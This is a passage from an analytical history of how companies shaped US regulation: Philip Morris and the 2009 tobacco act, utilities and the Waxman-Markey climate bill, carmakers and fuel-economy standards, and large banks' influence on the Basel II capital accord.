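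Consultants then built a database of anti-smoking organisations, their leaders and their funding. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a youth organisation, accepted money for an anti-smoking programme, though many local clubs refused to take part. A few years later, according to a Roll Call newspaper article quoted by PR Watch, Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading health group, secretly negotiated wording for a bill that both could support. The Senate passed FDA legislation in 2004, but it died in talks with the House. The 2009 Act grew out of the same bill.

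The anti-smoking movement did split over the bill, but Project Sunrise may not have been the cause. Some activists had long wanted to put the industry out of business, while others wanted to make its products less deadly. The Campaign also had its own reason to negotiate, since it and its allies in Congress thought they could not win FDA authority without a compromise.

### How much the documents can prove

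Few researchers who study lobbying get such good evidence of motive. Executives wrote these papers for each other, and lawyers marked some of them as privileged. The papers also let researchers compare what Parrish told the board with what the company told the public in the same period.

The internal documents are thinnest for the years when Philip Morris was bargaining over the bill. McDaniel and Malone found only 115 company documents from 2003 and none from 2004. By then the company had dropped several of its demands, and the archive does not show why. Executives had also known since 1998 that outsiders might read what they wrote.

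The papers are weaker evidence of what the company achieved, because many of them are plans. For example, the archive contains drafts of newspaper articles attacking anti-smoking groups, but a search of newspapers up to 2005 apparently found none of them in print. Lobbyists may also have exaggerated their success to their bosses. And because the papers come from only one side of the negotiations, they show what Philip Morris asked for but contain little about why legislators agreed or refused.

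### What the company asked for and what it got

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The table compares the act with Philip Morris's positions in its 2001 white paper and in internal papers from around that time.

| Philip Morris's position around 2001 | The Act of 2009 |
|---|---|
| Regulate cigarettes as cigarettes, not as medical devices | Creates a separate chapter of the law for tobacco |
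| No ban on cigarettes and no removal of all nicotine | Bars the FDA from doing either |
| No changes that make cigarettes unpleasant to adult smokers | Contains no such limit |
| Text-only warnings on 25% of the pack and 20% of advertisements | Requires pictures, on half of the front and back of the pack and 20% of advertisements |
| Keep terms such as "light" | Bans them unless the FDA approves the claim |
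| Judge safer products by their benefit to individual smokers | Judges them by their effect on the whole population |
| A separate, easier route for products that reduce exposure to toxins | Creates one |
| No marketing limits beyond the 1998 settlement with the states | Revives the 1996 rule and lets the FDA go further |
| Keep the 1965 clause that overrides some state rules and lawsuits | Lets states limit where and how companies advertise, but keeps much of the protection from lawsuits |

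Health groups won most of the disputed points and got companies to pay for the FDA's work through fees. McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris endorsed the 2004 version because it expected the bill to fail. That does not explain why the company still supported a very similar bill in 2009, when the president was ready to sign it.

The clause that stops the FDA from banning cigarettes may have made little difference, though it looks like the company's biggest success. Congress was unlikely to let an agency outlaw a product that tens of millions of adults used, and the FDA had argued in the 1990s that a ban would create a black market. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) strongly criticise the Act in *Compromise or Capitulation?* but concede that this clause and the one on zero nicotine do not hinder regulators very much.

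The menthol exemption mattered more. The Act banned cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry and chocolate, which few people smoked, but exempted menthol, which was in more than a quarter of the cigarettes sold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption was widely seen as a concession to secure Philip Morris's support. Seven former health secretaries protested in 2008, pointing out that about three in four black smokers chose menthol. The bill's sponsors replied that the FDA could still ban it, and the US Code's *Tobacco product standards* (2019) preserves that power. One of the seven, Joseph Califano, predicted in CorpWatch's *US: Opposition to Menthol Cigarettes Grows* (2008), a reprinted news report, that an attempt by the FDA to ban menthol would take years and then go to court.

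The rules on new products protected existing ones, since any cigarette on the market on February 15, 2007 could stay there without FDA approval. A newer one needed approval unless the agency found it "substantially equivalent" to an existing product, and for the first 21 months a company could start selling a product as soon as it had filed such a claim. In The New York Sun's *Loophole in Tobacco Regulation Bill Is a 'Gift' To Tobacco Companies*, Mitch Zeller, a supporter of the bill who later ran the FDA's tobacco centre, called a loophole in it a "gift" to the companies. Senator Edward Kennedy's staff answered that the FDA needed time to set up its new division. Companies filed thousands of claims, and by the middle of 2013 the FDA had ruled on only a few. Its first two approvals went to Lorillard, which had opposed the Act.

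The easier route for products that reduce exposure probably had more than one origin. Congress based its criteria on recommendations from the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body. But *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* reports that Philip Morris had seen the institute's committee as a chance to influence regulation. The experts may have agreed with the company without being swayed by it.

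Glantz and colleagues point out that health groups negotiated the main terms when they expected Republicans to stay in power for years, and that nobody reopened them after the Democrats won in 2008. Philip Morris had foreseen the risk of such a shift in 2001, and settling early protected the company from it. The House had passed a version in July 2008 by 326 votes to 102, so the sponsors had votes to spare and could probably have included menthol. But some of those votes may have depended on Philip Morris's support.

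### The resisters in court

Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued in Kentucky in August 2009, two months after the president signed the Act. They argued that the limits on advertising and the new warnings violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Philip Morris did not join the suit. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the rule that would have reduced most cigarette advertising to black text on a white background, because it banned harmless colours and images too. The court upheld the bans on sponsorship and branded merchandise, the requirement that the FDA approve claims about reduced risk and, in principle, picture warnings.

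The companies had more success against the pictures themselves. In 2011 the FDA chose nine, including one of a man with smoke coming out of a hole in his throat. Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued again, and in August 2012 an appeals court in Washington rejected the pictures by two votes to one, finding no evidence that they would reduce smoking. The agency withdrew them, and in 2016 health groups sued to make it issue new ones. It issued 11 in 2020. Reynolds challenged those in Texas, won in 2022, lost on appeal in 2024 and got another postponement in January 2025. More than 15 years after Congress ordered picture warnings, American cigarette packs still carried small text warnings from the 1980s.

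Another suit concerned the committee of scientists that advises the FDA on tobacco. The Act gives the industry three non-voting seats, which Glantz and colleagues objected to because companies had used their places on a government panel set up in 1968 to watch and obstruct research. Lorillard and Reynolds sued in February 2011 because some of the voting members had worked for makers of stop-smoking drugs or testified against tobacco companies. A few weeks later, the committee reported that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. In 2014 a judge barred the FDA from using the report, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2016 because the companies had not shown that the appointments harmed them. The suit may have slowed the FDA, but the agency also went years without acting on its own 2013 review of menthol.

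### Menthol and nicotine up to 2026

The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in April 2022, 11 years after the committee's report. It sent a final version to the White House in October 2023, and the Biden administration put off a decision the following April. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Reynolds, which had acquired the leading menthol brand, Newport, when it bought Lorillard in 2015, opposed the ban, as did Philip Morris. A Reynolds company gave about $10 million to a group that supported Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, although the ban had stalled before the election.

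Days before the withdrawal, the FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield* (2025) proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, about 95% below the usual level. The Act allows this because it forbids only a reduction to zero. Philip Morris had wanted to bar any change that smokers would find unpleasant, which would very probably have blocked the proposal. The proposal is evidence against Barker's description of an earlier version of the Act as industry capture, since an agency under the industry's control would be unlikely to have proposed removing nearly all the nicotine.

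The proposal would give companies two years to comply after the FDA issues a final rule, so the limit could not affect any cigarette sold in 2026. Menthol cigarettes also remained legal under federal law that year. California and Massachusetts have banned their sale, using powers that the Act left to the states. Reynolds challenged a similar ban in Los Angeles County and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which helped negotiate the Act, says that the law's full potential to save lives "has yet to be realized".

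### Who gained from drafting and who from suing

Philip Morris's clearest gain from helping to draft the law was the menthol exemption. It moved the decision from Congress, which could have banned menthol with a single sentence, to an agency that had to collect evidence and answer comments, and could expect lawsuits. The exemption has kept menthol cigarettes legal under federal law for 17 years. Lorillard, the maker of Newport, gained even more because it depended on menthol far more than Philip Morris did.

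The lawsuits were most successful against the picture warnings and the limits on advertising, where the companies had strong constitutional arguments. Philip Morris benefited from both victories. It had asked for text-only warnings in 2001 and accepted pictures to get the bill passed, and its rivals' lawsuit then kept the pictures off its packs. Its chief executive had prepared for this by mentioning "First Amendment reservations" in the letter that endorsed the bill. The company could therefore keep presenting itself as reasonable while others argued its case.

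If limits on advertising would have protected Marlboro's lead, as Reynolds and Lorillard feared, the lawsuits also hurt Philip Morris, because the ruling on colour and images removed part of that protection. Philip Morris still had about half the market ten years after the Act. This fits the critics' prediction that the law would preserve the company's position in the market, but it had also held about half the market before the law.

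Philip Morris gained less than it had hoped in court. It cited its support for regulation in its defense against the Justice Department's racketeering suit, but a judge ruled against it in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009. The easier route for products that reduce exposure proved useful in 2020, when the FDA allowed the company's former sister company, Philip Morris International, to advertise IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, as reducing exposure to harmful chemicals. A year later, the US International Trade Commission blocked imports of IQOS because it infringed Reynolds's patents.

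Philip Morris's cooperation did not last. In 2015 it joined Reynolds and Lorillard in suing the FDA over a demand that companies get approval for some label changes, and a judge partly agreed with them the next year. In 2020 it filed its own suit against the new picture warnings. The company no longer needed the health groups' goodwill to get the Act passed.

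## US carbon trading and fuel-economy standards, 2007 to 2020

In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could limit them without a new law. Some states were already acting on their own. California had passed a law to cut its emissions and had written carbon dioxide limits for new cars, which 13 other states and the District of Columbia were ready to copy. Ten states in the north-east were setting up a market in emission permits for power plants. In 2008 both main candidates for president promised a national climate law.

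Power and oil companies faced the threat of regulation mostly in Congress, where 41 senators can block a bill. Carmakers faced it mostly from agencies that could act without another vote in Congress, at a time when two of the largest carmakers depended on government loans. Companies in both groups decided to bargain. The difference in venue largely explains why the carmakers' bargain became a rule and the power companies' did not.

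### Companies and environmental groups write a model bill

In the 1990s most large emitters belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which spread doubt about climate science and helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. BP and DuPont left the coalition in 1997, others followed, and it closed in 2002. In January 2007 several former members joined the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a group of companies and environmental organisations that asked Congress for a mandatory national limit on emissions.

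Most of the companies had concluded that they would lose a fight against regulation. Eileen Claussen, the head of one of USCAP's founding environmental groups, told Vormedal (2011, *States and Markets in Global Environmental Governance*) that every chief executive in the coalition thought regulation was inevitable. Jim Rogers, who ran Duke Energy, which got nearly 70% of its electricity from coal, told a coal executive that legislation was coming and that "we can help shape it or we can stand on the sidelines".

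USCAP wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government would set a yearly limit on emissions and issue one permit for each ton allowed. Companies would have to hold a permit for every ton they emitted and could buy and sell permits among themselves. Companies would pay much less if the government gave them permits than if they had to buy them at auction, so USCAP's members cared a great deal about who would get free permits.

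In 2008, a Senate bill offered coal-burning utilities fewer free permits than Rogers wanted. Although Duke was already a member of USCAP, he spent more than $2.8 million on lobbyists and helped to defeat the bill. USCAP's members then negotiated among themselves until the end of the year. The Natural Resources Defense Council's press release *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009) reports that 26 corporations and five environmental groups backed the resulting blueprint. According to Vormedal, the companies could no longer lobby for anything weaker than the text, and the environmental groups could not ask for anything stronger.

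Henry Waxman, the new chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, gave USCAP the committee's first hearing of 2009, on the day the group published its proposal. *The U.S. Climate Action Partnership* (2009), the committee's transcript of the hearing, lists 14 witnesses, all from USCAP. Republicans complained that they had received the text only that morning and that the witnesses were at a press conference while members made their opening statements. In March Rogers and Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund went to the Capitol to comment on the draft that Waxman was preparing with Ed Markey. In May Waxman said of USCAP's proposal, "we used that proposal as a model for our legislation".

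Readers can easily check the resemblance against the U.S. Climate Action Partnership's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009). In the table, an offset is a cut in emissions that someone outside the system makes and sells to a company to use in place of a permit.

| | USCAP's proposal, January 2009 | Waxman-Markey bill, June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions by 2020, from 2005 | 14% to 20% | 17% |
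| Cut by 2050 | 80% | 83% |
| Offsets allowed each year | 2 billion tons at first, rising to 3 billion if costs were high | 2 billion tons |
| Free permits | A "significant portion" at first, then a phase-out | 85% at first, then a phase-out |
| Permits to protect electricity and gas customers | About 40%, through local distributors | 35% for the electricity industry and 9% for gas distributors in 2016 |

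### Who got the free permits

President Obama had campaigned to auction every permit, and his first budget still assumed a full auction. Waxman preferred USCAP's approach, and Obama gave up on the full auction in March 2009. Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?* reported that 85% of permits would be free and 15% auctioned in the first year.

Analysts quoted in Scientific American's *Why the Right to Emit Carbon Dioxide Is Given Away* expected a permit to cost $15 to $20 in 2016, which would have made that year's permits worth $80 billion to $108 billion. At those prices, the electricity industry's 35% share would have been worth roughly $28 billion to $38 billion, and the oil refiners' 2% share about $2 billion. The power companies received enough permits to cover about 90% of their emissions, and in return they accepted the 17% target for 2020.

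A few members stood to gain on balance. Exelon generated more than 90% of its electricity in nuclear plants, which emit almost no carbon. In Indiana, where power plants burned mostly coal, each megawatt-hour produced nearly a ton of carbon dioxide, so a permit price of $15 a ton would have added nearly $15 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. Where coal plants set the market price, a nuclear plant would have received the higher price without paying for permits. Exelon could expect a net gain equal to 36% of its operating income, and Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a California utility with no coal plants, could expect 8%.

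Duke could expect only to limit its losses, since the free permits would have covered most of its costs. Its support was strategic, unlike Exelon's, which was sincere. Part of the value of Duke's free permits would also have gone to its customers, because state regulators set local distributors' prices and would have made them pass the value on. Coal plants that sold power on the open market would not have had to do so. *Waxman-Markey (ACES 2009)* (2009), a memo by Point Carbon for Greenpeace, concluded that free permits would keep some of these old plants running longer.

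USCAP may deserve less credit for the permits than the table suggests. ConocoPhillips, BP and Shell were also members, and ConocoPhillips's chief executive testified beside Rogers. The group proposed giving drivers roughly the same protection from higher prices as electricity customers, yet refiners got 2% of the permits. If membership in USCAP had been enough to win permits, the oil companies should have done better. The economist Robert Stavins offered a simpler explanation, that Waxman used permits to win the votes he needed from coal-state Democrats. Rick Boucher, a Democrat from the Virginia coalfields, took part in the final bargain, as did the utilities' trade association.

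USCAP probably did more to make giving away permits respectable. Environmental groups had endorsed free permits in writing before the bill existed, so Waxman could tell nervous colleagues that business and environmentalists agreed.

### From the House to the Senate

The House passed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 on June 26, 2009. Among its opponents, ExxonMobil spent $27.4 million on lobbying in 2008 and $29 million in 2009. Southern Company, which faced the highest compliance costs of any utility, spent more than $21 million on climate lobbying in 2007 and 2008. The US Chamber of Commerce spent $145 million on lobbying in 2009, though it was also fighting Obama's health reform. Supporters spent heavily too, including PG&E, which spent more than $27 million on lobbying in 2008.

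USCAP members BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips also helped fund opposition to climate legislation through the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The institute published warnings about the cost of the legislation and asked its members to send employees to rallies against it. Staying in the institute doesn't prove that the three companies wanted the bill to fail, since an oil company has many reasons to belong to its trade association. But they could have left, as Exelon and PG&E left the Chamber of Commerce in protest at its position. BP and ConocoPhillips stayed in the institute and left USCAP in February 2010, because they thought USCAP favoured coal at their expense.

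The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. John Kerry, Joe Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham wrote a new version and, unlike Waxman, bargained directly with the opponents. Vormedal reports that the Petroleum Institute and the Chamber agreed not to attack the bill in public in exchange for concessions. The first draft put only power plants into the permit market, charged oil companies a fee linked to the permit price and gave heavy industry extra time. The oil companies, which had done badly in the House, won this separate arrangement while their association was threatening to fight.

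None of it became law. In April 2010 Fox News reported that the White House opposed a petrol tax that Graham was supposedly proposing, although the senators had already dropped the fee on which the story was based. Graham blamed the Democrats and left, no other Republican took his place, and by the end of July the sponsors had given up. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and more than 200 local groups had also opposed the Senate bill, which they considered a bailout for polluters.

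Vormedal concludes that the bill failed despite industry's support, and blames Obama's lack of engagement, the Republicans' success in calling the plan "cap-and-tax" and the approaching elections. This explanation is persuasive for the last few months, when the large associations kept quiet. It explains less well why so few senators were willing to vote for the bill after two years of advertising and lobbying against it.

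### An estimate from share prices

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure how much the lobbying mattered. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. US law requires them to disclose how much they spend and on which bills, but not whether they would gain or lose from those bills.

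The economists Meng and Rode used two markets to estimate how cap and trade would affect each listed company's value. In one, people bet on whether the United States would adopt the policy, and the price of a bet showed how likely they thought it was. The other was the stock market. For example, if the chance of adoption rises by 10 percentage points and a company's shares do 0.5% worse than they otherwise would have, investors seem to think that certain adoption would cost the company about 5% of its value. Meng and Rode based their estimates on many price movements and compared them with what each company had spent on lobbying.

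Companies that expected to gain or lose more from the Waxman–Markey bill spent more on lobbying. Expected winners outspent expected losers, but the losers' lobbying had more effect. Meng and Rode used this finding in a game-theory model of companies lobbying against each other, and estimated that lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago institute where Rode worked, puts the chance at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it. Meng and Rode value the 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

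On these figures, the bill had a 45% chance of failing even without lobbying, so the study is compatible with much of Vormedal's account. Meng lists several of the same political causes in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, along with the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their 60th vote. The Senate's rules may also explain why each dollar the losers spent had more effect, since they needed only 41 senators to block the bill, while the winners needed 60 to advance it.

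The study is a poor guide to whether helping to draft a rule brings more influence, because it sorts companies by how investors expected the bill to affect them. A company such as Duke, which would have lost a little and lobbied for a softer bill, may count as an expected loser along with ExxonMobil. The method also cannot classify the Chamber or the Petroleum Institute, because they have no shares. Any free permits a company had already won would appear in its share price as a smaller loss. The 13 points therefore measure influence over whether the bill passed, not USCAP members' influence over its text. The figure also depends on the model and on betting-market odds that may have been wrong.

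According to emLab, Meng's research group in California, Meng and Rode found that giving free permits to carefully chosen companies could raise a carbon-trading bill's chances of passing, partly because each extra dollar of lobbying has less effect than the one before. A sponsor would want to give permits to the companies whose opposition does the most damage. Refiners may have been among those companies, given how few permits they got and how hard they fought.

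USCAP's companies had expected worse regulation if the bill failed, and the EPA did try to impose it. Its Clean Power Plan, proposed in 2014, aimed to cut emissions from power plants by 32% from 2005 levels by 2030. American Electric Power, a coal-burning utility that had supported cap and trade, objected that the agency wanted "too much too soon". Opponents sued, the Supreme Court put the plan on hold in 2016, and the Trump administration replaced it with a far weaker rule. The chief executives who thought regulation was inevitable had overestimated the threat, at least for power plants, while Southern Company and ExxonMobil had judged it better or been luckier.

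### Carmakers accept one national standard

USCAP's members shaped a carbon-trading bill that never became law. The carmakers negotiated fuel-economy standards that took effect, but a few years later they helped to reopen them.

Carmakers initially resisted regulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), which campaigns for stricter standards, describes several decades of their opposition to rules on pollution, safety and fuel. In 2007 Congress was considering a requirement that new cars and light trucks average 35 miles per gallon (mpg) by 2020. The industry's main trade association opposed it, then joined General Motors, Ford and Chrysler in asking for a later deadline and only 30 mpg for light trucks, but Congress adopted the 35 mpg requirement.

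Carmakers worried more about California. The Clean Air Act lets the state set its own vehicle standards if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may copy them. Carmakers had sued, arguing that federal fuel-economy law preempted state limits on carbon dioxide. If they lost, they would have to meet California's average separately in each state that adopted it. A company that sold mostly pickups in one state and small cars in another could meet a national average and still miss the standard in the first state.

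In May 2009 President Obama announced a settlement with ten carmakers, California and the unions. New vehicles would average 35.5 mpg by 2016, under standards that the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would write together. California would accept cars that met the federal standard, and the carmakers would drop their lawsuits. Each company put its commitment in a letter, according to *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy* (Freeman 2011). Freeman, a law professor who had worked on the deal in the White House, thinks everyone was ready to settle after 30 years of fighting over fuel economy. General Motors and Chrysler also had little choice, because they depended on federal loans.

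The carmakers agreed to meet roughly what the 2007 law required for 2020 about four years early, in 2016, according to *America's New Fuel Economy Cartel* (Yandle, 2009). The industry's explanation was that, unlike the states' proposal, the new structure let companies average their sales across the whole country (Grist, 2009). Yandle, an economist, suspected that the carmakers had another reason to like the arrangement, which he called a cartel. If every company has to add the same expensive equipment at the same time, none can win customers by leaving it out. That may have made the earlier deadline easier to accept, but companies that wanted such a cartel would hardly have fought the 35 mpg target two years before.

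Car dealers and the Chamber of Commerce had made no such deal and kept challenging California's waiver in court. Judge Garland dismissed their case, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, in 2011 because they had not shown that the waiver harmed them.

### The price of 54.5 miles per gallon

The second round of talks, in 2011, covered cars built from 2017 to 2025, with a headline figure of 54.5 mpg by 2025. EPA and NHTSA (2011) published the outline in August, after discussions with individual carmakers and letters of support from the companies and California in July. The agencies said they expected to propose the rule by the end of September. The main terms were therefore settled before the rule was proposed, and anyone who objected in the public comments was opposing a deal that the agencies, California and most of the industry had already endorsed.

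The carmakers got favorable terms in return for their signatures. The actual limit was 163 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, which EPA (2012) describes as equivalent to 54.5 mpg only if companies met it entirely through fuel economy. They could also earn credits in other ways, for example by fitting air conditioners that leaked less. *New Markets for Pollution and Energy Efficiency Credit Trading* (2015) explains that companies could trade credits as well, so one that fell short could pay another that had done better. The paper also contrasts the new limits with fuel-economy standards that had barely changed between the early 1980s and 2005. Until 2021, the limits tightened more slowly for light trucks, on which the Detroit companies made most of their money, than for cars. Volkswagen, which sold few light trucks, refused to endorse the deal because of this difference.

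The most valuable term turned out to be a review that required the EPA to decide by April 2018 whether the standards for 2022 to 2025 were still appropriate. General Motors and California had both agreed to a single national standard, but each kept a way out of it. General Motors (2011) wrote to the agencies that it could not know how technology and costs would develop, and that this mid-term evaluation was the basis for its support. The California Air Resources Board (2011) promised to take part in the review but reserved the right to contest whatever the federal agencies decided.

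Without the deal, California's limits would probably have covered 14 states, and the weaker federal standard would have applied elsewhere. The companies therefore seem to have had little influence over how strict the rule was in its early years, but considerable influence over its form. The review postponed the hardest decision until a later president might be in office. Philip Morris had gained a similar delay when Congress left the decision on menthol to the FDA.

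### The industry reopens the deal and splits

After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the EPA hurried to finish the review. In January 2017, a week before Obama left office and more than a year before the deadline, it decided to keep the standards. The carmakers' association asked the new administration to undo that decision. The EPA announced in March 2017 that it would reconsider, and it withdrew the decision in April 2018 (EPA 2018).

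In *Don't Roll Back the Vehicle Fuel Standards*, Freeman accused the industry of wanting to "renege". The charge is only partly fair. General Motors had said from the start that its support for the later years depended on the review, and the companies could reasonably object that Obama's officials had cut it short. Still, the companies had accepted the targets when their own position was weak and asked to loosen them within weeks of a friendlier president taking office, as tends to happen when support is strategic.

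In August 2018 the Trump administration went further than carmakers wanted, proposing to freeze the standards at their 2020 level and end California's power to set its own. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2019) treats this as a break with the approach that had kept federal and state standards together since 2009. The freeze was worth less to carmakers than it looked, because Europe, Japan and China would still demand efficient cars. It also revived the risk of separate federal and state standards, which had led carmakers to negotiate in the first place, since California was certain to sue and might win.

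Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen approached California, and in July 2019 the state agreed to accept a nationwide average of roughly 50 mpg by 2026 from them. The target was slightly lower than the Obama administration's and was due a year later. The Justice Department investigated whether the four companies had broken competition law by coordinating, but dropped the matter early in 2020.

The administration withdrew California's waiver in September 2019. According to the Harvard Law Review, 22 other states joined California in challenging the withdrawal. General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota, Nissan and Hyundai entered the litigation on the administration's side, saying they wanted a single national standard. In 2020 the federal agencies required improvements of 1.5% a year, compared with about 5% under the old rule.

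The companies' interests only partly explain the split. General Motors and Fiat Chrysler had the least efficient fleets in the industry and stood to gain from looser limits. Honda had one of the most efficient fleets and had invested in meeting the old limits. Hyundai and Nissan also had efficient fleets but backed the rollback. Trump was threatening tariffs on imported cars and parts at the time, which gave Asian companies a strong reason not to anger him. Ford's fleet was in the middle, and its choice is harder to explain from its cars alone.

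On November 23, 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the election, General Motors left the group defending the Trump administration's rollback of the standards. Nissan had left by December 4, and the Climate Litigation Database records both departures. General Motors had accepted the standards under Obama and supported loosening them under Trump, but it dropped that support after he lost.

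Biden's EPA restored and then tightened the federal greenhouse-gas limits on vehicles. In 2025 Congress cut the fines for missing fuel-economy targets to zero and cancelled California's waiver for its newest car rules. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all federal greenhouse-gas limits on vehicles. Opponents challenged the decision in court.

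## Banks and the rules on how much capital they must hold

The carmakers' bargain gave them a chance to reopen their standards later. Large banks gained a different kind of continuing influence from Basel II, a 2004 international accord on bank capital, which let them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. In 2023 American banks instead openly fought a plan to raise their capital requirements. By December 2026 regulators were about to lower the requirements.

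### A capital requirement in numbers

A bank's capital is mostly money that its shareholders have put in or left in the business, rather than money it has borrowed from depositors and others. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more of it can survive larger losses. Banks usually want less capital than regulators do because borrowing is cheaper. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, attributes the lower cost of borrowing largely to tax advantages and the implicit promise of a government rescue.

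The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, agreed on the first international minimum in 1988. Its accords have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. Under that first accord, Basel I, a bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight and had to hold capital worth at least 8% of the total:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

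Government bonds could have a weight of zero, so a bank needed no capital for them. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%. The table shows what happens to a bank with $100 million of these loans if the weight falls to 50%. It assumes that the loans earn $1 million a year and ignores the interest on the extra borrowing.

| Risk weight | Capital required | Yearly return on capital | Capital left after $5 million of losses |
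|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 million | 12.5% | $3 million |
| 50% | $4 million | 25% | None, and the bank is insolvent |

Basel I gave a loan to a solid company the same weight as a loan to a shaky one. Shaky borrowers pay more interest, so a bank could take more risk and earn more without adding capital. Banks also cut their capital requirements by moving loans off their balance sheets. Capital levels were starting to fall by the late 1990s, and in September 1998 the committee announced a review. The new accord was supposed to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as before and to make competition between banks fairer.

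### How the banks' models got into Basel II

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of large international banks, had been lobbying regulators since November 1997 to give more recognition to banks' own systems for measuring risk. It had unusually good contacts. A former chairman of the Basel Committee had helped to found it, and its managing director, Charles Dallara, was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the committee from 1998 to 2003. Before the negotiations started, the IIF set up a steering committee to advise the regulators on drafting.

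Regulators were sceptical at first. At the conference where the committee announced its review, economists from the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings of their borrowers. Two economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that large American banks' rating systems were far less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first draft, in 1999, contained only a few paragraphs on the idea. The IIF kept lobbying in private and published a report in February 2000 on how robust the models were. By the middle of that year, according to Lall, every member of the committee had accepted the idea, and its working group on credit risk had begun working informally with the IIF on how to include internal ratings. The second draft, in 2001, set out the approach in detail.

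Under this approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the accord turns the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The banks design the models, which supervisors must approve.

Small banks could not afford such models and had to use standard weights. They also joined the negotiations too late to change much. An executive at an American association of community banks recalled that by then the modelling approach was "already set in stone". When five large developing countries complained in 2002 that the accord would put their banks at a disadvantage, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". An official impact study later forecast that banks using the advanced approach would need up to 26.7% less capital, while banks on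 standard weights would need 1.7% more. If that forecast was right, the accord would miss both of the committee's aims.

Other associations of financial firms also got rules they wanted. In 2001 the derivatives industry persuaded the committee to drop an extra capital charge on credit derivatives. Banks that specialised in packaging loans into securities complained about the weights on these securities. For banks with their own models, the weight on the highest-rated securities fell from 20% in the first draft to 7% in the final accord. Rated securities of this kind caused some of the banks' largest losses in the crisis that began in 2007. One former committee member told Lall that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

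### Whether access brought influence

Lall thinks the large banks won because they got involved first. Regulators and banks put work into an early idea, and it becomes harder to abandon with every draft. Good information mattered more than size, since the five American banks with the most influence on the accord held only 36% of the country's deposits. Lall expects a head start to decide the outcome only when no legislature seriously checks the result, which is usually the case with technical capital rules.

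Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, reached a different conclusion using archives and interviews with participants in the same negotiations. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the regulators, but access did not always give them influence, and where they had influence it sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. Disagreement among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, and no single condition was enough for success.

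Goldbach describes one such disagreement, over a charge for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and computer failures. In the United States the charge would have applied to banks but not to the securities firms that competed with them. Goldbach also compares what each group wanted with what it got, and finds that for at least part of the negotiations, international banks had 17 proposals accepted and 26 rejected, while the Basel Committee had 28 accepted and 17 rejected.

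These figures are evidence against the idea that banks dictated the accord. But a count gives a minor definition the same weight as the use of internal models, and it includes proposals that regulators would have adopted anyway. Lall's evidence has the opposite weakness, because the main requests Lall traces through Basel II all succeeded. Both accounts could be right if regulators rejected most of the large banks' requests but granted the few that were worth the most.

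Lall has the stronger case on internal models, because the regulators were sceptical at first and changed their minds while the IIF was lobbying them, before its opponents got involved. But regulators would probably have replaced Basel I even without lobbying, since they had their own reasons for wanting to change its crude risk weights, and they might still have allowed some use of models.

Banks could also work through their own governments. *The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked voting records from the Basel II and III negotiations and finds that a regulator's probability of opposing a proposal rose by 30% if its country's leading bank opposed it. But a regulator and a bank may share a worry about their country's economy without either having persuaded the other.

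### How German banks' models measured risk

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested what banks did with their new discretion. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, only 45 chose to use their own models, but these were large and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others that still had standard weights. The bank estimated default probabilities for both.

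If two banks lend to the same company, they are both estimating the probability of the same event, so their estimates should be similar. If the estimate is consistently lower at the bank where it affects the capital requirement, the requirement is probably influencing the estimate. The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million and covered 2008 to 2012. The table shows averages for loans from the 45 banks.

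| | Loans where the bank's estimate set the requirement | Loans still on standard weights |
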